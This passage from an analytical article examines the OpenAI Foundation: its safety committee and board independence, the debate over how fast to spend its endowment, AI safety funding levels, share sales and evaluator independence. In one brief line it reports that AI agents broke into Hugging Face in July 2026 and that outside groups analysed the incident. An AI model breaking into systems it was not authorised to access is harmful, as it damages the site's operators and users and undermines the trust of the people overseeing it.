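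Several critics doubt that the committee will do much. In September Mowshowitz wrote that the committee's only role that really matters is overseeing how OpenAI manages risk, and that he saw few signs of it doing so in practice. Its chair, Kolter, had made no public comment on the recent safety incidents, according to the TechCrunch report. He had earlier said, in a news story carried by Fortune (2025), that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The committee may be working hard in private, but outsiders can't judge that from its public silence.

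The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, but much of the danger that Christiano describes would come earlier, while a company is training models or using them internally. The committee can also require "mitigation measures", which might include pausing a training run. The Midas Project also worried that OpenAI could define safety and security narrowly enough to exclude decisions about computing power or the timing of releases. Shareholders' interests could then influence those decisions.

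Christiano's appointment also appears to meet both states' requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. But one commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Christiano's statement counted nine people who sat on both boards, enough to outvote Christiano and Kolter easily. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried to assert itself in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but his quick return rather supports Weissman's point. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told Vox that the Foundation would never make a decision that was bad for the company.

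Other commenters on LessWrong worried about Christiano's independence. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, said that ties to the company had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity. Christiano confirmed there that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and that he had not addressed this publicly before. He said he owned no OpenAI equity. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to limit what they say publicly in exchange for influence inside powerful institutions while others stay independent. Christiano's call in November for companies to stop improving their algorithms suggests that he speaks more freely than such an exchange would require.

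## How fast to spend, and what the money could do to AI safety funding

The Foundation's board also decides how quickly to spend the money. Taylor announced the target of $1 billion over a year on 24 March 2026. The next day, David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in *$1 billion is not enough* that this was far too slow and called on the Foundation to spend tens of billions of dollars every year.

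### Three futures

Manheim concludes that the Foundation should spend early whichever of three futures it expects for OpenAI. In the first, OpenAI keeps growing as its models gradually improve. Its shares would then gain much more than 5% a year, so a Foundation that gave away only 5% would keep accumulating wealth instead of using it. In the second, OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world. The Foundation would be richer still, but its grants would hardly matter, because AI would already be curing cancer and ending poverty. In the third, the AI boom ends in a crash, and the Foundation ought to have sold its shares while their price was high.

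The risk of a crash is a good reason to sell shares, but not to spend the proceeds at once. The Foundation could put the money in government bonds and make grants for decades. The case for spending quickly depends much more on how soon transformative AI arrives. That case is stronger for AI safety than for most causes, because a method of controlling AI is useless if it arrives after the systems it was meant to control.

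Michael Townsend, replying to Manheim, argued that the Foundation should wait if its shares are about to multiply, because it could give far more later. Many grantees, he said, would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. Manheim answered that with that much growth, the Foundation could give substantially both now and later. A hundredfold rise over six years would turn a $150 billion stake into $15 trillion, and he estimated that giving away $20 billion a year would use up only about 13% of that. With compound growth included, the giving would reduce the final stake by about 11% if done at the end of each year, or 25% if done at the start, so his argument still holds. But a hundredfold rise would also make OpenAI worth more than $50 trillion. At more ordinary growth rates, the Foundation would gain less by waiting, and spending $20 billion a year would reduce its stake.

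### Whether anyone could spend it well

Tobias Häberli agreed that it would be bad for the Foundation to keep giving less than 5% of its assets a year, but he did not agree that it should reach 5% immediately. He pointed out that Coefficient Giving, which has over a decade of experience, did not direct more than $1 billion in a single year until 2025. He wanted the Foundation to set ambitious public targets, perhaps 5% by 2028. Manheim called that "insanely conservative" for an organisation that expects AGI so soon. Häberli then asked whether the whole board expects AGI that soon or only Altman does. Manheim thought this was a good question, but said that only very long timelines could justify the current pace.

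A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *$1 billion is not enough* thought that giving away $10 billion productively was close to impossible. The commenter argued that good data on what works is scarce and that a funder needs years to learn how to interpret it. Without that skill, a funder can't easily tell which experts to hire, and billions of dollars attract fraud. The commenter worried most about AI safety, where a large influx of money could make good research hard to find among confused or mediocre work.

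Manheim replied that the Foundation could hire people with track records from places like the Gates Foundation. Meanwhile, it could give through organisations that are ready for more money, such as GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective health charities, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty. He would rather the Foundation waste some money than move slowly enough to avoid all waste. When pressed, he said these two organisations could take "at least $2-3 billion", well short of tens of billions. He also agreed that giving is harder in a young field like AI safety.

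Later events gave Manheim some support. In July, Coefficient raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, as *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes. That shows GiveWell can take such sums, but it also fills some of the gap he wanted the Foundation to fill. Coefficient is on track to give about $2 billion in 2026, twice its 2025 total. A post listed in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. Most of this evidence concerns global health and poverty, so it supports faster giving in general more than a rapid expansion of AI safety grants.

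### Who should pay for alignment research

Manheim argues that making AI safe is the company's purpose, so the Foundation should demand that the company do alignment research and pay for it. He does not think the Foundation should save its money for this research, or should need to fund it at all.

This is reasonable for research on OpenAI's own models, and the Foundation has the legal powers to insist on it. But the company can't credibly pay for independent checks on itself, and it has little reason to fund research that mainly helps people oversee its rivals. If the Foundation followed Manheim's advice exactly, it could multiply its giving without adding to AI safety work outside OpenAI.

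### The promises in proportion

The Foundation reported $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025. Of that, $1 billion is 0.6%, a 5% payout would be $8.35 billion, and the $25 billion pledge is 15%, or 18% if the warrant is excluded from the assets. Taylor fixed the pledge in dollars and the shares have risen, so at November's valuation of OpenAI the pledge could be less than 8% of the stake.

The $1 billion target also counts approved grant agreements rather than cash paid out. By late September the Foundation had paid nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy story cited in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

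If half of the $25 billion pledge went to resilience and were split equally among its four areas, model safety would get about $3.1 billion, which is roughly $310 million a year over ten years or $1 billion a year over three. This is not the Foundation's plan, and its announcements so far favour health. If resilience keeps its current share of the money announced for health and resilience, about 37%, the same calculation gives model safety $2.3 billion.

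### What AI safety groups receive now

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety outside the AI companies. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

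Manifund, a platform where donors fund AI safety projects, compiled figures for the main funders up to 1 November 2026. Its 2025 total for Coefficient is higher because it includes some broader work on global catastrophic risks.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
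| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | About $53 million |

These sums come to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but these totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gave it through another, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers causes such as animal welfare. Manifund appears to have based the Foundation's $250 million on the $130 million Zaremba announced for all four resilience areas, so the $250 million probably overstates the money for model safety. The table excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

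Funders other than the Foundation expect to give about $1.6 billion in 2026. Giving $1 billion a year would put the Foundation level with Coefficient. An extra $310 million a year would add about a fifth to the other funders' total in 2026, but would have added more than half in 2025. Other funders are growing so quickly that the Foundation's money will matter less the longer it waits.

Even the smaller sum would be large for individual organisations. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The research group FAR.AI needed several funders to raise just over $30 million (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

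### Where "$40 billion a year" comes from

Stan (2026) gave a much bigger number in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, an article in The Next Web, writing that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That estimate covers every cause, though the headline makes it easy to mistake for AI safety money.

Stan took the figure from an interview with Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, which Smith (2026) published as *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger was restating a rough calculation by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three fortunes at their May valuations:

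- the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion;
- about $90 billion from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth;
- about $60 billion from Anthropic's employees, whose donations the company matches.

The total is $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed the donors would want to spend 10% of it each year, or $37 billion, and Berger rounded this up.

The Foundation accounts for about $22 billion of that estimated yearly spending, but its actual target was at least $1 billion. Using $1 billion instead lowers the estimate to about $16 billion, nearly all from people at Anthropic. Even that may be too high, because Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that the new donors will pay out money at rates closer to the low end of existing donors' rates.

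No one knows how much of Anthropic's wealth will go to AI safety. Berger said Coefficient has "basically no idea" what to expect, because the donors are individuals making their own choices. Fortune (2026) reported on AI workers' interest in farm animal welfare, for which one campaign raised $2.3 million. If the donors gave away $15 billion a year and a tenth went to AI safety, that would be $1.5 billion, well above what the Foundation would spend on model safety even at the faster pace assumed above.

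### Too few people to spend it

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 appeal for job applicants, Coefficient said it expected each new recruit to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, the Foundation would need between three and ten grantmakers to spend $310 million a year on model safety, and between ten and 35 to spend $1 billion. The smaller team looks achievable within a year or two, but its recruits wouldn't be joining an organisation with a decade of experience in the field, as Coefficient's do.

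One commenter, who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage was so severe and named five established groups that could use another $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that such groups may be waiting for a review, or may want other funders so they don't depend on Coefficient. Finding a gap in the field and then a founder to fill it takes much more staff time than renewing a good grant. The Foundation could therefore start quickly by supporting existing groups, and its money would be especially welcome to those that want a second large funder.

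Hiring experienced grantmakers may only shift the shortage to other funders. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, left for the Foundation in July 2026, and as of November Schmidt's website listed no successor.

Researchers and managers are scarce too. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* says the main limits on starting new organisations are the supply of founders and of people who can manage a whole subfield. It suggests ways to use large sums with fewer people, such as backing insurers against losses from rogue AI agents or promising to buy useful products once someone develops them. These ideas are exploratory, and guarantees alone would not produce much alignment research.

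More money can still ease the shortage of researchers. The head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring was METR's main constraint, and that fundraising affected hiring because AI companies pay so much. Higher salaries could draw people from those companies, or simply raise pay for people who already work in AI safety. Computing power, which the Foundation plans to supply, is easier to buy.

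### Turning shares into cash

The Foundation must sell shares, or borrow against them, to pay for most of its promised grants. A stock market listing would make selling much easier. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), but has since moved the expected date to the first half of 2027. Existing shareholders often cannot sell until some months after a listing.

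Private sales are possible in the meantime. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. But private demand is limited. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it expected. By early December it had raised about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

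If the Foundation sold $25 billion of shares now, it would need more from investors than OpenAI can raise, and would compete with OpenAI for the same buyers. Manheim's proposal therefore probably has to wait for the listing. Model safety grants could be funded before then, because a sale of $310 million would be less than 3% of what OpenAI has just raised.

Manheim argues that if selling shares would make the price collapse, the company was never worth that much. But the price could collapse even if the business were sound, because private buyers are few and might take a large sale by the controlling shareholder as a bad sign. Manheim accepts that a sale could look like a loss of confidence, but thinks this is less likely if the Foundation visibly spends the money. He adds that protecting the share price for employees and investors is not a charity's job, and that the Foundation would keep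 control through its Class N shares.

OpenAI's recent results make delay riskier. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and revenue for the quarter was nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If the share price fell, the Foundation would have to give up more shares for each grant. It could still meet its pledge unless the stake lost about 85% of its end-2025 value, but the board might delay selling in the hope of a recovery.

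### Safety money tied to AI companies

Stan mainly argues that the budget for scrutinising AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. The Foundation's wealth is almost entirely in OpenAI, and the expected gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff depend on Anthropic's value, so both sources of money could shrink at the same time. AI-related shares dropped sharply in October 2026, which made both companies' listings less certain, according to 金融界's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026).

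AI shares could fall even while the technology keeps improving and spreading, and safety groups could then lose funding just when they needed it. For example, lower prices can hurt AI companies' profits, and 金融界 reported that the price of AI output had dropped 35% since late June. If shares fell because progress had stalled, safety research might also become less urgent.

The field already relies heavily on one donor, Moskovitz. He supplies most of Coefficient's money, is paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and is contributing to Lightcone Commons. Funding from the Foundation would make the field less dependent on him but would also make it dependent on the Foundation. When the Foundation approves grants, it could protect its grantees by selling enough shares to cover several years of funding.

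### Whether evaluators can take the money

Outside groups have already investigated OpenAI's failures. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two groups to analyse what had happened. One of them, Redwood Research, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. If that grant had come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, outsiders would have had less reason to trust the findings.

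Some groups have strict rules about funding from AI companies. METR has not accepted any, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading companies, though it was once willing to take money from some employees. It does use substantial free access to companies' models. Its rule covers companies and their staff, so it is unclear how METR would treat a charity that controls a company. Since most of the Foundation's directors also run OpenAI's board, accepting its grants would be hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how METR keeps its research accurate.

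The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety groups, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient invests in for-profit AI companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that no financial interest affects its funding of AI policy. The OpenAI Foundation can't donate its OpenAI shares without giving up its endowment.

Other groups accept some industry money. The research group Epoch AI says in *Support us* that it receives funding from organisations that work on AI, and it has built a mathematics test with OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Many groups would therefore probably take the Foundation's money, especially for research that does not involve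 judging OpenAI.

Groups that refuse the Foundation's money could still benefit from its grants to others. If it paid for alignment research at universities, for example, Coefficient and other funders could move some of their own money to evaluators that won't take OpenAI's. But those funders might instead decide that AI safety had enough money and turn to other causes.
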